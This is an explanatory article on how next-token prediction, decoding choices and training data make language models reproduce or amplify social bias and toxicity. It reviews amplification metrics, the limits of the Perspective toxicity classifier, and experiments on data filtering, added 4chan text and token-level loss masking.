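# How next-token prediction reproduces and amplifies bias, toxicity and insecure code

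## How a causal language model writes, and what counts as amplification

A large language model is a neural network that estimates what text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Developers train it on enormous collections of prose and program code, largely from the web. Software then writes by using the estimates to pick a continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Chatbots, autocomplete and coding assistants all work this way.

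The training text contains stereotypes about social groups, insults and threats, and code with flaws that an attacker can exploit. Language models produce all of these. How often they do so depends on the training text, the procedure that picks each continuation, the user's prompt and any later training. Sometimes the output is about as bad as the training text, and sometimes it is worse. Telling these cases apart is hard because "worse" needs a comparison, and researchers have used several.

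### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. A causal language model uses only the earlier tokens to assign a probability to each possible next token. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes GPT, Claude and Llama as causal language models.

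The probability of a whole text follows from the next-token probabilities by the chain rule:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". So the probability of "The nurse said that she" is the probability of "The" as the first word, times the probability of "nurse" after "The", and so on up to the probability of "she" after "The nurse said that". The rule holds exactly for any probability distribution over texts. A larger last factor for "she" than for "he" is therefore enough for the model to express a stereotype about nurses, without any separate representation of it.

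To get these probabilities, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit z and divides by the total:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u)

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The exponential is never zero, so every token, including slurs, has some probability in every context.

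Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the training text, this loss is −log P(the token that actually came next). The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The training procedure averages the loss over many positions, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this on more text. The model always receives the true preceding tokens, even where it predicted different ones.

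Aboulalaâ shows that minimising this loss is the same as maximum-likelihood estimation, which means choosing the parameters that make the training text most probable. Suppose the words "The engineer said that" come before "he" or "she" many times in the corpus, and the pronoun is "he" in 70% of those cases. A model that gives "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. The loss rises to 0.76 if the model exaggerates the skew to 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.69 if it treats the two pronouns equally. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so training penalises both exaggerating the skew and removing it.

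Real models only approximate this ideal. Most long contexts occur once in the corpus or never, so the network must generalize from similar ones. Still, the objective measures only how well the model matches the text. As Aboulalaâ puts it, "no term in its objective refers to the world", and a high probability means that a sequence is typical, whether or not it is correct. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of bias, a model trained repeatedly on sentences like "The professor said that he" might come to associate professors only with male pronouns.

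### Turning probabilities into text

At each step, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token from that list. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the basic rules with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The table below gives each token's logit and its probability at three temperatures (T). The last two columns apply truncation to the same numbers.

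| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 10 | Top-k (k = 2) | Top-p (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.16 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

Plain sampling draws a token at random using the probabilities in the T = 1 column, so "all" comes up 44% of the time. By the chain rule, text sampled this way token by token is an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". It gives the same text every time, which tends to be generic and repetitive.

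Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each by every possible token, and again keeps only the most probable. With a width of two, it would keep both "all" and "the" in the example. If the best token after "all" had a probability of 0.5 and the best after "the" had 0.9, the pair beginning with "the" would be more probable, at 0.30 against 0.22. Greedy decoding would miss that pair because it keeps only "all". Beam search works well for machine translation, where the input largely determines the output, but badly for open-ended writing.

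Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely token, and values above 1 spread it more evenly. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, practitioners mostly choose T by trial and error for each application.

Truncation discards unlikely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p, so the set is smaller when a few tokens hold most of the probability. In the example, "all" and "the" together reach only 0.77, so top-p at 0.9 also keeps "your".

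Samplers truncate the distribution because the small probabilities of many unlikely tokens add up. If these tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, plain sampling is almost certain to pick at least one of them over 500 tokens, and everything the model writes afterwards is conditional on that token. Aboulalaâ describes top-p, typically combined with temperature, as the default in deployed conversational systems.

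At T = 1, "all" is 1.35 times as likely as "the". Temperature raises that ratio to the power 1/T, so at T = 0.5 it becomes 1.82. Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to zero and leaves the ratios between the rest unchanged. If the four tokens named four social groups, a low temperature would increase the lead of the most common group, while top-k with k = 2 would remove two of the groups from the text.

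### Base models and assistants

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. If a user types a question, the model continues the text, and a plausible continuation may be an answer, another question or an angry forum reply.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages. Instruction tuning continues training with the same cross-entropy loss, but on a collection of instructions and good responses. In preference alignment, raters, usually people, compare two possible responses and mark one as accepted and the other as rejected. Reinforcement learning or a related method then raises the probability of the accepted response. In their example, a user asks for help embezzling money, and the accepted response is a refusal. An assistant also normally has a system prompt, which is text from the developer that software silently places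 before the user's words.

The difference between base models and assistants affects what a measurement of bias shows. A base model's probabilities estimate how often things occur in text, so it makes sense to check whether they are accurate. An assistant's probabilities no longer estimate web frequencies, because developers deliberately changed them in the last stages of training. Comparing an assistant's output with a web corpus therefore measures the combined effect of every training stage. Much of the earlier research used base models such as GPT-2, and its numbers do not transfer directly to the assistants most people now use.

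### Three baselines for amplification

A model reproduces a pattern when the pattern appears in its output about as often as in a stated baseline, and amplifies it when the pattern appears more often or more strongly. In a simple example from Aboulalaâ, if a continuation is correct in 45% of contexts of a certain type, then writing it 45% of the time is right, and writing it every time over-represents it.

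Three baselines are in common use, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

The training text is the natural baseline for judging whether a model amplifies the flaws in its data. For instance, researchers can compare the share of sentences about engineers that refer to women in the training text with the share in the model's output. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for most commercial models because they do not have access to the training text.

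The model's own probabilities are the baseline for measuring the effect of the decoding rule. Plain sampling from a causal model at T = 1 reproduces them apart from chance variation, so any systematic departure comes from a different temperature, truncation or some other change to the sampling.

The world is the baseline for asking whether the output gives an accurate picture. For occupations, researchers usually take official labour statistics.

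The same output can amplify bias relative to one baseline but not another. Suppose that women hold 16% of engineering jobs and appear in 25% of the training sentences about engineers, and that the model's probabilities and its output both give them 15%. (These figures are invented.) The output then amplifies the corpus's skew toward men, reproduces the model's own probabilities, and happens to be close to women's actual share of engineering jobs.

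*Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from diffusion language models, which start from a page of blanks and fill them in over several steps. The sampler has to choose which blanks to fill first, whereas a causal model always writes from left to right. In stories about a manager, the model LLaDA put 66% of its probability on a female protagonist, yet its default sampler wrote one in only 21% of stories. Anyone who looked only at the stories would have attributed the shortage of women to what the model had learned. The paper also compares LLaDA's probabilities with US labour statistics across 60 occupations and finds a rank correlation of 0.80. The model therefore ordered the occupations much as the statistics do, though the percentages may have differed.

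### BiasAmp and the slope

Social bias is a systematic difference in how text treats or depicts social groups, and measuring it requires choosing a quantity to compare. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, found that researchers defined bias loosely as demographic inequality and measured it through proxies. Some compared how positive or negative the generated text was about different groups, and others measured how strongly particular words were associated with female or male terms. Most studies examined bias against the people a text describes, and fewer examined bias against the people who write the prompts, such as speakers of African American English, or the people the text addresses.

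Once there is a disparity to measure, the most direct measure of amplification is a subtraction:

BiasAmp = disparity in output − disparity in data

*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for software that marks school science answers. It measures disparity as the gap between native speakers and English learners in the share of answers that get a high mark. A positive BiasAmp means the software widened the gap already present in the human marks. A value near zero means it preserved the gap, and a negative value means it narrowed or reversed it.

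The same subtraction works for generated content. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) reports that women made up 25% of the engineers in an image generator's training data and 10% of those in its output. The gap between men and women widens from 50 points to 80, so BiasAmp is +30 points. Seshadri and colleagues instead measure the distance from an even split, which gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. Both conventions are valid, but figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same one.

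The slope measure takes the model's own probabilities as its baseline and looks at many prompts together. For each prompt, let b be the probability that the model gives to one group and s the share of outputs in which that group appears. Che and colleagues fit the line

log(s / (1 − s)) = α + β · log(b / (1 − b))

A slope β of 1 means that the odds in the output follow the odds in the model, and if α is also zero, the output is faithful. A slope above 1 means that the output exaggerates the lead the model gives to the more probable group. The constant α measures a shift towards one group across all prompts.

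When a causal model makes a single choice between two tokens, the slope is 1/T by the definition of temperature. At T = 0.5 the slope is 2, so an option with a probability of 50% stays at 50%, one with 60% rises to 69%, and one with 80% rises to 94%. In a longer text, temperature also affects all the words before the choice, so the measured slope may not be exactly 1/T.

LLaDA's default sampler had a slope of 1.80 across the 60 occupations. The manager stories show why the constant is also needed. A slope of 1.80 alone would have raised 66% to about 77%, so something else must have caused the fall to 21%. Che and colleagues did find a shift towards men in addition to the amplification.

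Slope and BiasAmp can also rank the same cases differently. If the slope is 2 and both measures start from the model's probabilities, an occupation at 80% men gains 28 points of disparity, while one at 95% men gains only 9 because its disparity has little room to grow. BiasAmp is therefore lower in the second case, even though the share of women there falls from one in twenty to about one in 360.

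### Measuring toxicity

Toxicity is rude, hateful or threatening language, and in practice it is whatever gets a high score from a classifier. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, set out the procedure that much later work has followed. They cut sentences from the web in half, had a model continue each first half 25 times, and sent the continuations to Perspective API. This is a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. They then reported two numbers:

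- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both measures depend on the most toxic continuation in a batch, so they can be high even for a model that is rarely toxic. Suppose each continuation has a 2% chance of being toxic, independently of the others. The chance that all 25 are clean is 0.98²⁵, or about 0.60, so the toxicity probability is about 40%. With 10 continuations per prompt, the number that *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) uses for its multilingual test, the same model's toxicity probability would be about 18%.

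The 40% figure also depends on every prompt carrying the same risk. If 2% of prompts always led to toxic text and the others never did, the average rate would still be 2%, but the toxicity probability would fall from 40% to 2%. An even spread of risk gives the highest toxicity probability possible for a given average rate. A toxicity probability of 0.5, roughly what Gehman and colleagues found for harmless-looking prompts, therefore implies that at least 2.7% of continuations were toxic.

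Expected maximum toxicity also grows with the number of texts sampled. For GPT-2 writing without a prompt, Gehman and colleagues report 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100. It depends on text length and decoding settings too. Gehman and colleagues sampled up to 20 tokens with top-p at 0.9, whereas *PolygloToxicityPrompts* allowed up to 512 tokens at a temperature of 0.7, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

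Simpler measures are better for judging how much of a model's output is toxic. The toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that the classifier counts as toxic, and average toxicity is the mean score across all continuations. The batch measures are better for judging whether someone who uses a product many times will eventually see something vile.

### How far the classifier can be trusted

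The classifier's mistakes affect all of these measures. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's ratings with their own judgement and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 texts by GPT-2. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, point out that the classifier was trained on comments from online discussions, so model output lies outside its intended use. They also noticed that cutting a continuation off after 20 tokens can leave part of a word at the end, which can look like an insult.

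Welbl and colleagues found that the methods they tried reduced toxicity, according to both human raters and the classifier. After strong measures, though, the raters often disagreed when the classifier still gave text a high toxicity score. This is to be expected, because once truly toxic text is rare, false alarms make up more of what the classifier flags, and lowering the score further mostly removes harmless text.

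Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic, and Welbl and colleagues stress that 0.7 indicates more certainty than 0.5, not worse language. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real corpus. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity on that data, and the classifier behaves the same way elsewhere, then the same score means only about a 27% chance in a corpus where 4% of texts are toxic.

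The errors are also uneven across groups, which complicates research on bias. Hartmann and colleagues collect the evidence in a review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Later studies found that it flags African American English and reclaimed slurs too often and implied hatred too rarely. One abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. Developers have also used Perspective to filter training data. If they then use it to score the trained model, the scores won't show what the filter wrongly removed.

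Toxicity scores also change when Jigsaw retrains Perspective, its classifier. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts of *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023 and found that retraining had reduced the number rated toxic from 21,744 to 11,676. The researchers also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd on toxic fraction, although the model had not changed. Toxicity scores from 2020 and 2023 therefore come from different versions of the classifier, and any trend between them is suspect unless somebody rescored the older texts.

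Perspective still runs in early December 2026, but rescoring text with it will soon be impossible. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed record. They do not think any existing classifier is a satisfactory replacement. Detoxify, the most common open one, was trained on Jigsaw's data and uses the same concept of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change without notice while keeping the same name, much as Perspective did. Open models such as Llama Guard take their definition from a written policy, so their results depend on who wrote it.

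### When the prompt does not match the training text

Comparisons with the training corpus have another problem, which even a perfect classifier would not solve. Seshadri and colleagues asked why a model that learns to fit its training data would exaggerate the biases in it. They examined the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose training images and captions are public. For each of 62 occupations, they compared the share of women in training images whose captions named the occupation with the share in images generated from prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". The model appeared to amplify the imbalance, measured as distance from an even split, by an average of 12.57 points.

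Most of that amplification came from how the generated images were compared with the training data. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of female mechanics, 68% had a caption that gave the gender, against 30% for male mechanics. For engineers, women made up 40% of the images whose captions gave a gender and 10% of those whose captions did not. The overall figure of 25% combines both groups, but the test prompts never mention gender, so they resemble only the captions without it. Compared with the training images for those captions, a set of generated images with 10% women shows no amplification.

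Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer step by step:

| Training captions in the comparison | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |

When the training captions were used as prompts, amplification dropped to 0.68 points. This figure understates amplification because many captions state the gender, so the model only has to follow them. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05 points. With both restrictions in place, amplification was still statistically significant for two of the four prompts, but about two thirds of the original effect came from the mismatch between prompts and training captions.

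The experiment used images, but its reasoning is about conditional probability, so it also applies to text. A corpus may contain many phrases like "the female engineer", after which "she" is nearly certain. A test prompt such as "The engineer said that" has no such gender cue. The correct baseline from the corpus is therefore how often "she" follows contexts like the prompt, not how often women appear near the word "engineer". Studies that use the model's own probabilities as the baseline avoid this mismatch, because the baseline and the generated text come from the same prompt.

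Wording can change the gender skew even among prompts that don't mention gender. In the same experiment, "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women. A study that used only one of these prompts could have reported a skew toward either gender, depending on the prompt.

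## How the training text sets the model's probabilities

The training loss pulls the probability of a single token, such as "he" after "The engineer said that", towards how often it follows those words in the data. It also pulls the probabilities of whole sentences, where toxicity and stereotyping usually appear, towards their frequencies, but a close match is less assured as the text gets longer. This leaves room for dispute over whether language models reproduce the flaws in their training text or exaggerate them. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed the training text and measured what the resulting model wrote.

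### From the loss to the rate of toxic text

Let A be any kind of text, for example toxic passages of 20 tokens. Let p(A) be its share of the training data and q(A) the probability that the model writes it under plain sampling. Suppose the model had a dial θ that multiplied the probability of every text in A by e^θ and then rescaled all probabilities to sum to 1. With the dial at zero, a small turn changes the expected loss per text at the rate

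d(loss)/dθ = q(A) − p(A)

If the model writes toxic passages more often than the data contain them, this rate is positive, so turning the dial down lowers the loss. If the model writes them less often, turning the dial up lowers the loss. The loss stops improving only when the model writes toxic passages as often as they appear in the data. Real networks have no such dial, but any combination of parameters that acts like one will move in the same direction during training. The same argument applies to other kinds of text, such as recipes or insecure code.

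Real training never quite reaches the minimum, so the next question is how far the rates can differ when the loss is nearly as low as possible. The expected loss has two parts. One is the entropy of the data, which no model can remove. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over texts x from the data. KL is zero only if the model matches the data exactly, so it is the avoidable part of the loss. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits the error for every kind of text:

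|q(A) − p(A)| ≤ √(KL / 2)

Sorting all texts into two bins, A and not-A, discards information, so the KL divergence between the two-bin distributions is at most the full KL divergence. This two-bin divergence is also at least 2(q(A) − p(A))². Combining the two inequalities and rearranging gives the bound.

KL adds up over tokens, so the bound weakens as passages get longer. An avoidable loss of 0.01 per token is tiny next to the total loss of 2.40 per token that Welbl and colleagues report for their main model. At that avoidable loss, the bound keeps the model within 7 percentage points of the data for a single token. It allows a gap of 32 points for a 20-token passage and 100 points for a 200-token passage, so at that length it no longer limits the gap.

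Even the 20-token bound only loosely limits how often the model writes toxic text, because toxic passages are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of the data and the avoidable loss over 20 tokens is 0.2. An exact solution of the two-bin formula shows that the model could write toxic passages up to about 21% of the time. It could also write them once in a million texts, which would add only 0.08 to the loss. Leaving out a rare kind of text adds little to the loss, because the loss weights each kind of text by how often it appears in the data.

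Welbl and colleagues prove a related result about filtering a model's output. In their example, a faulty classifier flags any text about female actors as toxic, and the software accepts flagged texts only once in 100 million attempts. Readers would almost never see a text about an actress, yet the loss on a 1,000-token document would rise by at most 0.018 per token, because the penalty applies once per document and is averaged over its tokens. A small rise in loss on text about some group therefore doesn't rule out bias, although a large rise can reveal it.

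### What a few added sentences do

An n-gram model, the simplest way to turn corpus statistics into predictions, counts which words followed the previous n − 1 words in the training text and converts those counts into probabilities. Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, compared 81 such models with 162 small transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. They trained both on about 1.5 million Wikipedia sentences plus up to 1,000 stereotypical sentences written by GPT-4o, at most 0.07% of the data.

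The test was CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other expresses its opposite or a weaker version. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability, so 0.5 is neutral. The n-gram scores rose by no more than about one percentage point. The transformers moved further, as these averages for models with the standard attention mechanism show:

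| Wikipedia version | No added stereotypes | A third of them | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 2020 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 2024 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Kabir and colleagues describe a nearly linear rise, but only the 2018 models rose at both steps, while the others rose and then fell. Most scores started on the anti-stereotypical side and ended near neutral, so the added sentences did not make these models clearly stereotypical. The experiment is good evidence that transformers respond to very small changes in the data, but weak evidence that they amplify them. Transformers probably differ from n-gram models here because a transformer uses the same parameters for many similar contexts, whereas an n-gram model learns only about exact word sequences.

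The n-gram results also show that the score depends on more than the corpus. On unmodified Wikipedia text, models with n = 6 scored 0.26 under one smoothing method and 0.49 under another. Smoothing assigns probabilities to word sequences that the corpus does not contain, which include most six-word sequences. Transformers have no explicit smoothing rule, but they must also generalize to contexts absent from their training text, where counts do not determine the probabilities.

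### How much toxic text web corpora contain

Estimates of toxicity in training data depend on how toxicity is defined. Welbl and colleagues report that 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's training text and 0.6% of those in C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, have a Perspective toxicity score of at least 0.5. C4's share is lower partly because its developers had removed pages containing words on a blocklist. C4 has 365 million documents, so 0.6% is still about 2.2 million.

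Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used a broader definition. They had GPT-4o classify a million pages each from Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), C4 and FineWeb. Their categories cover hate and violence, sexual content, self-harm, illegal activity and "ideological harm", which includes health disinformation. They report that 2.1–4.1% of the pages promote such harms. Another 3.4–10.6% discuss the same subjects without promoting them, as news reports and health advice do. A filter that removes pages by subject alone would therefore remove more harmless pages than harmful ones.

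These figures are estimates from a classifier that makes mistakes. Mendu and colleagues checked it on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. The classifier found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it called toxic were toxic. Perspective found only 51% of the toxic pages, mainly because it targets fewer kinds of harm. The share of harmful pages in C4 could therefore be much higher under the broader definition than Perspective's estimate of 0.6%.

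*Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that most corpora still contain toxic content after developers filter them by web address or by lists of bad words. Rewriting the text and adding context reduced the toxic content significantly.

### What happens when developers filter the data

Toxic training text affects output. Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and sampled 20-token texts from it without a prompt. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 0.16, against 0.33 for GPT-2, whose training data had about seven times the share of toxic documents. Since every unprompted sample has the same chance of being toxic, 0.16 implies that about 0.7% of single samples were toxic. This is close to the 0.6% of C4 documents that are toxic, although the match may be partly luck, because scoring 20 tokens for toxicity is different from scoring a whole web page.

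In a cleaner experiment, the researchers trained the same kind of model on three versions of C4 and varied only the filter, which removed every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The table gives each model's chance of producing at least one toxic text when it generates 25 texts of up to 100 tokens, and its loss on toxic documents.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | Loss on toxic documents |
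|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 2.62 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 3.16 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 3.28 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter cut the unprompted figure from 0.12 to 0.03, or from about 0.5% to 0.12% of single texts. The middle filter gave 0.08, so only the results with prompts fall steadily as the filter gets stricter. Even the strictest filter left a 24% chance of a toxic text after a toxic prompt. A model can assemble insults from words and grammar it learned in harmless documents.

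The filters removed many documents that did not score as toxic. The mildest one discarded 15% of C4, although only 0.6% of C4 had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, so only about one in 25 of the removed documents scored that high. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted C4 about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. Human raters nevertheless saw little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the output was.

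Filtering also worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model's loss was almost identical on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors, at 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it was higher on the sentences about women. Loss rose more on text about minority ethnic groups than on text about European Americans, and it rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Loss was already higher on tweets in African American English (5.53) than on tweets in White-aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

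Perspective's own errors probably explain much of this. It scored 27.9% of the tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others, so a filter that relies on it discards a larger share of African American English. Its errors also distort the evaluation of the filtered model. It still gave continuations of prompts in African American English a higher toxicity probability (0.22 against 0.14), although human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects.

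The filtered model's scores show a similar problem with the word "gay". The word appeared in 4.1% of the texts that Perspective flagged from the unfiltered model and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest filter. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations that mentioned the word and judged about a third to be false alarms, a third unclear and a third toxic.

### Whom the filters remove

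In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters that developers use besides Perspective, using English sentences from Common Crawl. The four were Hatebase, a list of slurs; a list of sexual vocabulary from Shutterstock that C4's developers used; the toxicity classifier from the open Dolma corpus; and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities.

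Most of the uneven treatment came from the Shutterstock list. It flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61% and 47%. The list flagged 99% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8% and HateBERT 0.4%. Hatebase flagged sentences mentioning transgender people slightly less often than those mentioning cisgender people. The bias therefore depends heavily on which filter a developer picks.

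These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Among those sentences, the sexual-vocabulary list is much more likely to flag the ones about transgender people. This does not mean that the list would remove 77% of all web sentences about transgender people.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This is not a general error rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and the students agreed only moderately with each other after correcting for chance. Still, the result is consistent with Mendu and colleagues' finding that a large amount of text discusses a harmful subject without promoting harm.

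The same filters also let harmful text through. Stranisci and colleagues ran three newer safety classifiers on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each classifier labeled between 1.5% and 4.2% of them unsafe, often for reasons the filters do not cover, such as privacy.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, ran the opposite experiment. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. Because the amount of C4 was fixed, a loss of clean text could not explain the results.

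As expected, more 4chan text generally made the base model more toxic, but the researchers' attempts to reduce that toxicity had a surprising result. Their main method, activation steering, finds directions in the network's activations that correspond to toxicity and pushes the activations away from them while the model writes. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is a Perspective score from 0 to 100, for prompts from ToxiGen (statements about minority groups) and RealToxicityPrompts. The loss on ordinary web text measures how much steering damages the model.

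| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

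At every steering strength, the model trained with 4chan data was less toxic than the clean model, but strong steering raised its loss much more. It is therefore fairer to compare rows with a similar loss, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The 4chan model does have an advantage, particularly with weak steering, but it is smaller than the comparison at equal strength suggests.

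The proposed explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some must share directions. In a toy model, Li and colleagues found that rare patterns overlapped most with others, and the overlap shrank as the patterns became more common in the data. If a model sees little toxic text, steering it away from toxicity would also steer it away from unrelated concepts. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of the 25% 4chan model detected toxicity better than those for the clean model, but only by about one percentage point on average. The gain came more from a few parts of the network that had become good at detecting toxicity, and steering uses those same parts.

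The benefit also appeared without steering. Direct preference optimization, a type of preference alignment, lowered the clean model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts to 29.7 and the 10% 4chan model's to 13.0. After ordinary instruction fine-tuning, the difference was much smaller, 28.0 against 25.8. The best share of 4chan text for steering was about 10%, and above that the steered models became more toxic again. Li and colleagues do not recommend a particular share for larger models, and their result gives no reason to add 4chan text to a model that will receive no further treatment.

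### Learning from toxic text without learning to write it

Filtering deprives a model of examples it may need to recognize abuse, and leaving the examples in teaches it to produce abuse. Both effects come from using one loss for every token. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, separate the two with a method called SLUNG. A classifier first labels each token as high-risk (r = 1) or low-risk (r = 0). The loss for a document is then

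loss = −Σᵢ [(1 − rᵢ) · log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens) + rᵢ · f(xᵢ)]

Low-risk tokens keep the ordinary loss, while high-risk tokens use one of two alternatives. The masked version sets f to 0, so the model is neither rewarded nor penalized for predicting them. The unlikelihood version sets f to log(1 − P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)), which penalizes the model for assigning them a high probability.

In both versions, the high-risk tokens stay in the context. If a forum post contains an insult and then a calm reply, the model never learns to produce the insult, but it has to process the insult to learn to predict the reply. The link between data and output that the dial argument described therefore no longer holds, because toxic passages can be common in the training text without the loss pushing the model's rate of toxic output towards their frequency.

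The researchers tested SLUNG on the last four billion tokens of OLMo-1B's training, replacing about 5% with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Ordinary training on these documents produced the most toxic output. The original model, which was not trained on them, was the least toxic and the worst at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Both versions of SLUNG recognized toxicity better than ordinary training and generated less of it. The advantage remained after instruction tuning.

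"Understanding" here means only how well a simple classifier can separate toxic from harmless comments using the model's internal activations. Non-toxic Reddit sentences alone did not improve it, so the improvement depended on the toxic ones. The unlikelihood version was worse than the masked version at predicting harmless Reddit text, which suggests that the penalty spread to the forum's general style.

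Labelling individual tokens can also make ordinary filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping their knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. One of their methods ignores the loss on medical tokens but leaves them visible to the model, as masked SLUNG does. The other also ignores the loss, but replaces the tokens with a placeholder so the model cannot see them.

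Filtering tokens harmed the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did, for the same reduction in medical ability. This gap grew as the models got larger. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting the training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, while filtering documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

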